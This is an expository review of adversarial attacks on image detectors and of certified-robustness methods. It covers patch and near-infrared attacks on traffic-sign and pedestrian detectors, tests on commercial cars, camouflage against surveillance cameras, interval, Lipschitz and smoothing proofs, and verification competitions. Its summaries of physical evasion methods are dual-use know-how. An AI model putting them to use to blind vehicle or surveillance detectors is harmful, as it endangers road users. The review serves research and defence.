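Thys and colleagues (2019) extended patch attacks to pedestrian detection, targeting YOLOv2. Wu and colleagues report that two person-hiding patches succeeded against a more recent YOLO detector on 68.5 and 58.7 percent of 426 photographs. Training the detector on stop-sign patches hardly helped, with rates of 67.6 and 64.6 percent afterward. Wu and colleagues added the patches to the photographs only digitally, so the figures don't include the effects of printing, folds in clothing or a walking person's changing posture.

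The most striking long-range result is also digital. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, reported it in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024). They used video of nine vehicles, from a battle tank to a pickup truck, driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera. They trained a YOLOv3 detector on the footage and computed a single pattern, with an L∞ size of 8/255, to add to every frame. On daytime thermal video, recall fell from 70 to 4 percent.

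A pattern computed only from footage at 1,500 metres also worked at the other distances, where it reduced mean average precision from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same size left it at 0.55, and shuffling the pattern's own values gave 0.46. (The abstract puts the median reduction at this test's distances above 95 percent, but the seven reductions in the results have a median of 90.)

This does not answer the objection about scale, because the pattern is added after the camera has taken the image. A vehicle appears smaller at a distance, but the pattern keeps its size in pixels. An attacker would need full knowledge of the detector and access to the camera or its output, which van Lier and colleagues call a worst case. The pattern was also specific to its setting. The pattern made for daytime thermal video reduced average precision by 39 percent on night-time thermal video and by 29 percent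 in visible light. Each kind of footage had its own detector, so these figures reflect both a change of camera and a change of model.

Recall fell from 72 percent at a budget of 4/255 to 14 percent at 5/255, then rose to 37 percent at 6/255 and fell to 21 percent at 7/255. The searches at 6/255 and 7/255 must therefore have missed patterns that would have lowered recall further. Van Lier and colleagues chose 8/255 partly by looking at the altered images. They suspect that trained operators might notice the pattern.

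### Tests on commercial cars

An attacker who targets a car on the market normally has no access to its detector, so the attack has to transfer from a substitute model. Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE because earlier work had shown that these attacks could hide physical signs from detectors they were not designed for. They made each attack with two substitute models and applied it to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, which gives 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, car and sign. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

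The cars displayed every sign when there was no attack. The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 percent for transfer between research models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, and neither of those attacks worked on that car's speed-limit function.

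RP2 had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time between research models, yet one version of it hid the stop sign from this car on every run. A commercial detector can therefore be easier to fool than the models in the literature. FTE had fooled one unnamed commercial car in its designers' tests, but it failed on all four cars here. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reports consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, but the new results show that success on one car is weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

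With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 63 percent of the time would still fail in all three about once in twenty tries. The cars moved at only 5 mph, the speed limit in the test car park. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the detectors had far more chances to find the sign than they would on a road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands.

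### How memory blunts a hiding attack

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory of detected signs explains much of the gap between research models and commercial systems. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

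With such a memory, one detection at any point on the approach is enough to defeat a hiding attack. If the approach gives the car m separate chances to detect and store the sign, and the attack hides it with probability fᵢ at chance i, then

probability that the car never registers the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

If a car has five chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time at each chance succeeds overall 59 percent of the time. At 50 percent per chance, it succeeds 3 percent of the time. Memory helps attacks that make a car detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. At 50 percent per chance, those attacks succeed 97 percent of the time.

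Averaging over frames or distances hides this difference. Wang and colleagues applied the formula to their outdoor measurements, averaging over three speeds and a range of assumed memory times.

| Attack | Average success over distances | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimates depend heavily on how long a car must see a sign before storing it. The experiments showed only that one second is enough, so Wang and colleagues averaged over times from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a success rate of about 70 percent if the car needs a full second, and about 0.1 percent if it needs 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats the attack's chances of working at successive moments as independent. Successive views of a sign are very similar, so an attack that works at one moment will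 probably work at the next, and the true success rate may be higher.

The results from the four cars do not show that memory stopped the attacks, because the only car that any attack fooled has a memory, and the one car without a memory was never fooled. Poor transfer from the substitute models could explain most of the failed attacks.

### Infrared light

Many camera sensors record near-infrared light, which people cannot see, so an attack that uses it is harder to notice than a sticker. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2026), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues projected near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs with equipment costing less than 50 dollars. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. They explain that manufacturers often omit the filter because it makes cameras perform worse in low light.

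All ten of Zimmer and colleagues' hiding patterns worked from a fixed position 7 metres away, both indoors and outdoors. From a moving car, the patterns hid the sign in 79.8 percent of frames at 10 km/h and 85.7 percent at 30 km/h. The detector still found the sign in the remaining frames, which might be enough for a car that stores the signs it detects. Zimmer and colleagues expect defences that compare successive frames to have little effect. Their evidence comes from attacks that make one sign look like another, which fooled the classifier in up to 99.4 percent of frames. The evidence is weaker for hiding attacks.

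The physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, far dimmer than the 25,000 to 30,000 lux that Wang and colleagues measured on sunny afternoons. In simulation, the hiding attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time up to 3,000 lux, but at 5,000 lux its success rate fell to 85 percent against one detector and 56 percent against another. Full sunlight would probably defeat the attack, but dusk and deep shade might not. Zimmer and colleagues informed Tesla, Mercedes, Mobileye and two sensor makers of their findings, but they tested only detectors they had trained themselves, not any manufacturer's system.

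### From missed frames to missed stops

Failing to detect a sign in one frame matters only if the car then fails to brake. Wu and colleagues measured this in a driving simulator. The simulated car begins to stop once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. Without an attack, the car stopped safely at every speed from 20 to 40 km/h. With a patch on the sign, an undefended car missed more stops as its speed rose. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of them in one setting. It still missed more than 10 percent after Wu and colleagues matched the patch's brightness to its surroundings, which weakens the attack.

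These rates may not hold in the same study's outdoor test, where the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. A car travelling at 40 km/h that processes 20 frames a second would record about 14 frames over that stretch, more than enough to confirm the sign.

AdROD, the defence under test, randomly generates ten variants of the detector for each frame. Each variant receives a differently scrambled version of the image, so a patch that fools one may not fool the others. The system keeps confident detections, along with some weak ones on which the variants' outputs differ, since such differences suggest an attack. Running all ten variants continuously cuts the speed on a small onboard computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. A faster mode runs one detector and adds the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, so it cannot help with a sign that the detector has never detected.

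In the main simulation, the continuous mode missed no stops, and the mode that uses less computation rarely missed one at 40 km/h. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded in 2.5 percent of frames against the continuous mode and 5.8 percent against the other. The defence did less well on recordings from an outside vehicle-security challenge, where one patch's success rate fell from 75.9 percent to 31.0 and 34.5 percent. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 29 frames.

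Wu and colleagues also attacked the defence with knowledge of its design. The success rate on digitally altered stop signs rose only from 19.5 to 25.7 percent, but the attack may have been too weak to test the defence properly. It averaged over either two or ten variants, and did worse with ten, even against the undefended detector. A stronger attack might succeed, as stronger attacks did against the randomised defences of 2018.

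### The record of real attacks

Researchers carried out all of these tests. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams therefore give defences against adversarial examples a low priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. It adds that outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients or easily send it test inputs.

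Evasion without gradients happens in practice. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with a security company to collect 100 phishing pages, made by criminals, that the company's deployed commercial detector had missed. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the collection, shows pages with an odd background pattern or a blurred logo. These pages are false negatives, but it is harder to establish whether the criminals meant to fool a classifier, because only they know why they blurred the logo.

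*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines alleged real-world incidents, mainly from a public catalogue kept by the American research organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked a production system without malice. These cases show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone has a reason to use it.

In a widely reported demonstration from August 2026, the security specialist Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computer-generated pattern past a surveillance camera made by Flock, and by his account the system did not register a vehicle. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that his patterns had defeated eleven open-source models, and infers that they would also fool police body cameras. The tests on commercial cars give good reason to doubt that inference.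 Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports that no single pattern fools all eleven models, and that the public evidence for the physical result is one test on one camera, without raw logs or an independent audit. Paganini (2026), in *Project noRecognition*, also notes significant gaps between the simulations and real-world use.

A lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that detectors are safe, partly because a successful attack leaves little to record. According to Centrum.cz, a vehicle that the software fails to detect gets no database entry, so nobody can search for it later. Attackers may also have easier options, such as covering or removing a sign, which could explain the lack of attacks even if detectors are unreliable. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one car missed a stop sign altered with a sticker on every run.

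Lists of attacks also leave out accidental failures. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how repeated patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can make a pair of cameras misjudge the distance to an obstacle. This error is not a missed detection, but the lead researcher, Sara Rampazzi, stresses that it can happen without an attacker.

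## Mathematical proofs that a detection will hold

For a given input, a proof can settle what a failed attack leaves open, because it covers every permitted change at once, including changes that no attack has tried. For a detector with score g and a threshold of zero, the statement to prove about an input x is

g(x + δ) ≥ 0 for every ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A verifier is a program that looks for a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can turn a detection into a miss. The certified radius of an input is a perturbation size up to which a method has proved this. Certified recall is certified accuracy calculated only over inputs that contain the thing to be detected.

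### Interval bounds

Consider a small detector with two inputs and two ReLU units:

g(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.7

At the input (0.8, 0.3), the first unit receives 0.5 and the second 0.3. The score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the detector outputs "present". Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, which is an L∞ budget of 0.1.

Interval bounds track the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Here x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.3. The first term of the score is then at least 0.6 and the second at least 0.2, so the score is at least 0.1. This is above the threshold, so the detection holds for every change within the budget.

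For a general budget ε, the same steps give a lower bound of 0.6 − 5ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.12. The true lowest score is 0.6 − 3ε, which reaches zero only at ε = 0.20, when the attacker moves the input to (0.6, 0.5). The bound is too low because the method treats the two terms separately, using the highest possible x₂ in the first and the lowest possible x₂ in the second, although x₂ must have the same value in both. Interval bounds therefore can't prove that the detection is safe for budgets between 0.12 and 0.20, even though it is.

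Linear bounds avoid this loss by keeping the formula in terms of x₁ and x₂ for as long as possible. At every budget up to 0.20, both units in the example receive positive numbers and pass them on unchanged, so the score is exactly 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.7. The two effects of x₂ partly cancel, and the bound is exact.

Most networks have units whose input can be either positive or negative within the budget, and a linear method has to approximate the outputs of those units. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) describes a common approximation called convex relaxation. If a unit's input lies between −1 and 3, the relaxation allows any output between the true one and the straight line that joins the outputs at the two ends. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 0.75. A linear program can then find the lowest score over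 this larger set of outputs. If that score is above the threshold, the detection holds, but a score below the threshold may come from outputs the network can never produce.

### Incomplete and complete verifiers

An incomplete verifier either proves that an input is robust or gives no answer. Verification papers, such as *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026), often call a robust input that the verifier fails to certify a "false negative". This is different from a detector's false negative, such as a missed tumour. At a budget of 0.15, interval bounds give a false negative in the verification sense for the small detector, because they fail to certify it although it finds its object under every permitted change.

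As a remedy, Maleki and Adibi propose running a fast verifier first and a slower one on the inputs the first cannot certify, since one valid proof is enough for each input. On a network for handwritten digits, the slower verifier alone certified 22 percent of the inputs in 156 minutes, while the combination certified 36 percent in 72 minutes. At most 48 percent of the inputs could be robust, so the true robust accuracy lies between 36 and 48 percent. The 22 percent figure therefore considerably underestimates the network's robustness because of the verifier's limits.

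Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. The usual technique is branch-and-bound, which splits a problem that the bounds cannot settle into smaller problems and bounds each separately. With a budget of 0.14, interval bounds on the small detector give a lowest score of −0.10, which does not prove that the detection holds. If the range of x₂, from 0.16 to 0.44, is split at 0.30, the score is at least 0.18 in the lower half and at least 0.04 in the upper half. Every permitted input falls in one of the two halves, so the detection holds. Splitting into halves raises the certified radius from 0.12 to 0.15, and splitting into quarters raises it to 0.17. As the pieces get smaller, the radius approaches 0.20.

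Verifiers for larger networks usually split on the units instead of the inputs. Each split creates one branch where the unit's input is positive and another where it is negative, and the unit is exactly linear in each. The number of branches can double with every unit that needs splitting, so a complete verifier may run out of time on a network of moderate size and give no answer, as can happen with an incomplete verifier.

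### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach limits how steep the score can be. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its value never changes by more than L times the size of the change in its input. A detection with score g(x) then has a certified radius of at least

g(x) / L

This is the formula for the linear detector, with the steepest slope anywhere in place of the weights. For classifiers with many classes, the corresponding rule uses the gap between the two highest scores. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits this rule to Tsuzuku and colleagues.

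Computing L exactly is intractable for a deep network, so most methods multiply the constants of the individual layers. In the small detector, the first layer can double an L∞ change and the second can triple it, which gives L = 6 and a certified radius of 0.10. The true constant is 4, which would give 0.15. That is still less than 0.20 because the steepest slope occurs where x₂ is negative, far from this input. In an ordinary deep network, the product over many layers is so large that the certified radius is practically zero.

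Designers can instead build a network from layers that never enlarge a change, so L is at most 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, this restriction lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and rules out standard pretrained networks.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. It turns a detector into a new, smoothed one that adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original detector on each copy and outputs "present" if most of the answers are "present". Let p be the probability that the original detector outputs "present" on a noisy copy, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If p is above one half, the smoothed detector's certified L2 radius is

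R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. Ford and colleagues used the same expression as an estimate, which is correct only if the boundary is flat. Here it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a smoothed detector. For a given p, no other shape of boundary lets a shift of the input lower the vote faster.

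With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58, slightly above the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. A tester has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If the model classifies all of 1,000 copies as "present", the tester can be 99.9 percent confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 10,000 unanimous copies the radius is 0.80, so ten times the computation increases it by less than a third. Because of the remaining 0.1 percent chance of error, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average across 10,000 certified inputs.

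The smoothed detector's vote is random too. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) that someone who submits the same altered input often enough will eventually get a wrong answer, even if the alteration is within the certified radius.

An L2 radius also gives only a weak L∞ guarantee. On a 32 × 32 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.58 guarantees detection only for L∞ changes of up to 2.7/255. Covering the usual 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, which at p = 0.99 requires noise with a standard deviation of 0.75. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so this noise would obscure most photographs, and the original detector would still have to find the object in them.

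### Certified accuracy today

The best published CIFAR-10 networks with proofs of robustness are much less accurate than the best networks tested only with attacks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report figures for six image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be easy to verify. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 images in 200 classes.

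| Images and L∞ budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

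At 8/255, the certified network has a proven robust accuracy of 35.49 percent, while the most robust network scores 75.28 percent under AutoAttack. The certified network gets fewer images right without any attack than the other network does under attack. The verifier left only 1.34 percent of the images undecided, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is between 35.49 and 36.83 percent. Most of the gap therefore comes from the networks themselves rather than from weak proofs. Training that makes a network easy to verify also makes it less accurate. The 75.28 percent is only an upper bound on the other network's robust accuracy.

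Undecided images can also make it unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28 to 74.61 percent. The range for the standard network is 66.04 to 72.62 percent, so either could be more robust.

### The verification competitions

Since 2020, an annual competition has tested verifiers on shared tasks. Each case consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property to prove or refute within a time limit. In recent years a correct answer has earned 10 points and an incorrect one has lost 150. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025 and 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that it settled 2,575 cases in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, with 1,982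 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tasks changed between the two years, so the increase does not measure progress.

Vibecheck, a new entry, took second place in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 cases and gave no incorrect answers.

The share of settled cases depends heavily on which cases the organisers choose, so results for individual tasks are more informative. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four tasks.

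| Task | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 150 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Questions to chatbots | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Hard cases from the six classifiers above | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The malware task was easy enough that a deliberately simple verifier, which tries PGD and then linear bounds without branching, settled 149 of the 150 cases. The task's designers gave the organisers no description of it, so it is unclear whether the 29 counterexamples pass as harmless files or are only mistaken for another kind of malware.

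The chatbot task is closer to the property at the start of this section, because every case requires a proof that the output stays "positive". One of its two networks recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other works on medical queries. The designers reworded each positive sentence in many ways, converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers and took the smallest box that contains them. A proof therefore covers every rewording they generated, but not rewordings that fall outside the box. In 61 percent of the cases, the verifier found a point in the box that the network classified as negative. Such a point need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, so this figure is not the share of questions that have a rewording the network misses.

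In the traffic-sign task, no verifier proved robustness in any of the 45 cases. The networks' convolution weights are all +1 or −1, which saves memory but makes the output change abruptly. The perturbation budgets ranged from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps. The sample is small, with three images for each of three networks, but the 36 counterexamples suggest that most of the proofs failed because the networks were not robust.

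### Certificates for the positive class only

Ordinary certificates protect every class equally, but an attacker who wants misses gains nothing from false alarms. Zhang and Evans addressed this in 2018 with a cost matrix, a table of how harmful it would be to mistake each class for another. Their method trains a model to be provably robust only against the harmful mistakes, such as classifying malware as benign. For a detector with two outputs, the matrix has a single non-zero entry, for positive inputs that become negative. The share of positives with a proof is then the certified recall. On digits and CIFAR-10 images, the method reduced harmful errors while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

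Pfrommer and colleagues went further and designed a network whose positive answers are easy to certify. They make the score a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. A plane that touches a convex function at one point lies below it everywhere else. The gradient at x therefore gives a lower limit on the score for all other inputs, however far away. Their theorem states that a positive input keeps its label under every change smaller than

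r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*)

Here φ is an optional first step that transforms the input, Lip(φ) is its Lipschitz constant, and ‖·‖* is the dual norm from the formula for linear detectors. Without φ, the expression is the linear formula with the local gradient in place of the weights. It would be only an estimate for an ordinary network, but it is a guarantee here because the score is convex. The guarantee covers only positive inputs, because a convex score can rise much faster than its tangent plane, so the gradient does not limit how easily a negative becomes a false alarm.

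The small detector from the beginning is convex because it adds ReLU units with positive weights. Its gradient at (0.8, 0.3) is (2, −1), with an L1 norm of 3, so the theorem gives a certified L∞ radius of 0.6/3 = 0.20. This radius is exact, and computing it requires only one gradient and no branching.

Lowering the threshold enlarges every certified radius but causes more false alarms. Lowering the small detector's threshold by 0.3, for example, increases the certified radius from 0.20 to 0.30. Pfrommer and colleagues propose plotting the certified share of positives against both the perturbation size and the threshold, as a counterpart to the ROC curve. They compare methods at the threshold where the two classes have equal accuracy. This is fair to the methods, but a malware scanner normally has to keep false alarms far below misses, which requires a higher threshold and so would make its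 certified radii smaller.

One of their experiments uses Malimg, a malware dataset that represents each file as a 512 × 512 image with one pixel per byte. The detector has to identify one family, Allaple.A. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so replacing a byte changes its pixel by at most 1, and an L1 radius of r covers arbitrary changes to r bytes. For L1, the dual norm of the gradient is its largest entry in absolute value. If the score is 2 and no byte has a slope steeper than 0.01, for example, the certificate covers 200 bytes. Large inputs help because the network depends less on any one byte. The certified L1 radii were about a hundred times as large as those from randomized smoothing, but for L2 and L∞ the method was only comparable to others.

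It was also faster, taking 0.003 seconds to certify a file, compared with almost two minutes for smoothing. α,β-CROWN needed about six seconds to check a single budget, on a network the researchers had shrunk to keep the comparison feasible.

Pfrommer and colleagues call the malware result mainly illustrative. An attacker can reorder unrelated instructions without changing what the program does, but this may change thousands of bytes and take the file far outside any certified radius. The task is also to distinguish one kind of malware from others, not malware from harmless software. Convexity restricts what a network can learn. Without the first step φ, the convex network reached only 73.4 percent accuracy on its own training images of cats and dogs, although the researchers proved that some convex network classifies all of them correctly.

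### Object detectors

A proof for an object detector must cover more than whether a score stays above a threshold, because a single perturbation can change a box's class, confidence and position at once.

The overlap causes the same problem as x₂ in the small detector. If a predicted box coincides with a true box of 100 × 100 pixels, and a verifier has shown that each predicted edge can move by at most 10 pixels, the lowest possible IoU is 0.64, when all four edges move inwards. The object therefore still counts as found at a threshold of 0.5. A method that bounds the shared and combined areas separately would divide the smallest shared area, 6,400 pixels, by the largest combined area, 14,400 pixels, and get 0.44. This is below the threshold, so the method can't prove that the object will still be found. Its bound is too low because no single predicted box can produce both areas.

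Non-maximum suppression also complicates these proofs. Most object detectors propose many overlapping boxes, keep the one with the highest confidence and delete those that overlap it strongly. A perturbation could raise the confidence of a badly placed box until the detector keeps it and deletes a good one. A proof that the good box stays above the confidence threshold would not rule this out.

The 2026 competition included a simplified detection task. Its network is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller core, which takes images of 52 × 52 pixels and proposes 845 boxes. The property holds if, for every permitted change, at least one box, not necessarily the same one each time, still predicts the same object with enough confidence. Ladner and colleagues' published totals and scores imply that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases and found no counterexample for the other six. This is encouraging,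 but the property covers only the network's raw output, before non-maximum suppression, and the network is far smaller than one that a car would use.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a full object detector, SSD, using layers with a limited Lipschitz constant. Its convolutions cannot enlarge an L2 change in their input, and the part that assigns classes has the same restriction. The part that places the boxes is unrestricted, because it remains unclear how well such networks can predict continuous quantities like positions. LipSSD therefore limits how fast confidence can fall but not how far a box can move. Lébé and colleagues offer no certificates, and they name box overlap, non-maximum suppression and the prediction of box positions as the obstacles.

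Lébé and colleagues' evidence comes from attacks. On a standard photo collection, adversarially trained LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher in average precision than the ordinary detector with the same training, under attacks that weren't used to train either one. The researchers know of only one earlier study of Lipschitz layers in object detection, which used a two-class maritime dataset and tested noise and blur instead of attacks.

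### Changes to a few pixels

A proof for an L0 budget has to cover every set of pixels the attacker could change. In a 28 × 28 image there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels, too many to check one by one. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from a linear lower bound on the score. Under such a bound, the worst choice is the five pixels that can each lower the score most. If the score is 0.60 and the five largest reductions add up to 0.58, the detection holds for all 2.4 trillion choices.

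When the sum is too large, FocusBranch splits the problem by location. It may fix one pixel as changed and tighten the bound for the rest, or divide the image into overlapping groups of pixels that together cover every possible choice. If the bounds are still too loose with all five locations fixed, it uses an exact but slow solver. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2 percent of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9 percent on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5 and 61.4 percent for the best earlier verifier. Nearly all the images were small greyscale pictures of digits and clothing, with only ten from CIFAR-10, so the result does not show how well the method works on ordinary photographs.

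### Refusing doubtful inputs

A weaker guarantee than a constant output may be enough if a person can examine doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and add a check that withholds the result when an attack might have changed it. If a detector has Lipschitz constant L, a scan that originally scored above zero can't fall below −Lε after a change within the budget ε, so every miss that the attacker causes has a score between −Lε and zero. The system can catch these misses by sending all scans in that range to a radiologist. For a detector with two outputs, this amounts to adding a second, lower threshold, and the radiologist must also review the healthy scans that score between the two thresholds.

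The guarantee requires a valid L, which ordinary networks lack. Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimate the slope near each input, and the proof covers an input only if its estimate is high enough. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, their checks refused every altered image in the tests, but the proof covered only 62 to 82 percent of these refusals. For the rest, the evidence comes only from the attacks tested.

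The method can also reject too many unaltered images to be practical. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. With an adversarially trained classifier, that fell to 32.2 percent. On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 0.1, the method rejected every altered image in the tests and only 3.6 percent of the unaltered ones.

### Variation between training runs

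Certified accuracy can differ greatly between networks that are otherwise alike. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed, which determines the random choices made during training. All ten were about 99.5 percent accurate. At an L∞ budget of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3 percent of 100 test images on average, but the standard deviation between the networks was 28.9 percentage points.

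They repeated the experiment with a detector of frost in pictures of Mars's surface. At a budget of 0.0009, the average was 39.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Choosing the best seed does not work reliably. For digits, a network with many certificates on one half of the test images also had many on the other half, with a correlation above 0.96, but for frost the correlation was as low as 0.31.

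Le and Cao compare these deviations with the gains that eleven papers report for new methods. All the gains are below 10 points and lack confidence intervals, and Le and Cao conclude that many may be due to chance. However, they used networks with ordinary training, which is why the budgets are so small (0.007 is about a fortieth of the usual budget for digits). Most research on certified accuracy trains networks specifically to be verifiable, and such networks may vary less. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust a certified accuracy from a single training run. It does not weaken any individual proof, since each proof concerns one finished network.

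### Rounding errors

A proof about a network usually treats its calculations as exact, but computers round them. Near the threshold, rounding can make a score negative when its exact value is positive. Le and Cao cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2021 found counterexamples to verifiers' robustness claims, and a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues in which rounding made 3 percent of the verifiers' answers wrong.

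The organisers of the 2025 competition had a related problem when they replayed counterexamples. The same input sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, so it violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of scores, one of which allowed a tolerance of one millionth. But a tolerance changes the property being checked, so one verifier can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample that violates only the relaxed version.

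For 2026, the organisers required the altered input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still received its points, but the result no longer counted against a rival that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle them for other computers. A hospital that relies on a certificate would need one that allows for rounding on its own hardware. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

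## The case for verifying detection in all conditions

Some engineers and researchers hold that a detector should be verified in all conditions, not just tested, if a miss would be dangerous. The argument has four steps:

- A test set measures a detector's average performance.
- In use, an attacker or a rare condition can select the inputs on which the detector does worst.
- Missed inputs lie very close to inputs that the detector finds.
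- A high test score therefore does not support the claim "it will detect this whenever it is present", which needs evidence about a whole set of conditions.

### How well the steps hold

Recall is an average, so it can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1 percent of a pedestrian detector's test images show fog. If its recall is 50 percent in fog and 99.9 percent otherwise, its overall recall is 99.4 percent, yet on a foggy morning it misses half the pedestrians. Robust accuracy is also an average. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that it describes randomly drawn inputs and gives no worst-case guarantee.

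Experiments have measured how far an attacker can lower recall, but real incidents give only weak support for assuming that someone will attack a particular detector. We can expect fog without assuming an attacker, but its effects on the image aren't chosen to exploit the detector's weaknesses. Random changes almost never match the small, coordinated perturbations that cause misses, so fog is dangerous mainly because it changes the image a great deal.

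The short distance between missed and detected inputs therefore matters mostly for deliberate attacks. Researchers have proved that this distance is short for linear detectors with many small weights and for a few artificial tasks, and have measured short distances in ordinary image networks. The distance is not short for every input, because a certificate can rule out any miss within a stated distance of some inputs.

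The conclusion follows even without the claim about closeness. A single miss refutes the claim of detection "whenever it is present", and an average detection rate below 100 percent can't rule out a miss. A perfect test score can't either, since the test covers only some of the possible inputs. The argument assumes that the user needs such a strong claim, but a spam filter that catches 99 percent of spam is useful without meeting that standard. The argument also requires evidence over a set of conditions, though this need not be a mathematical proof.

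### What "all conditions" could mean

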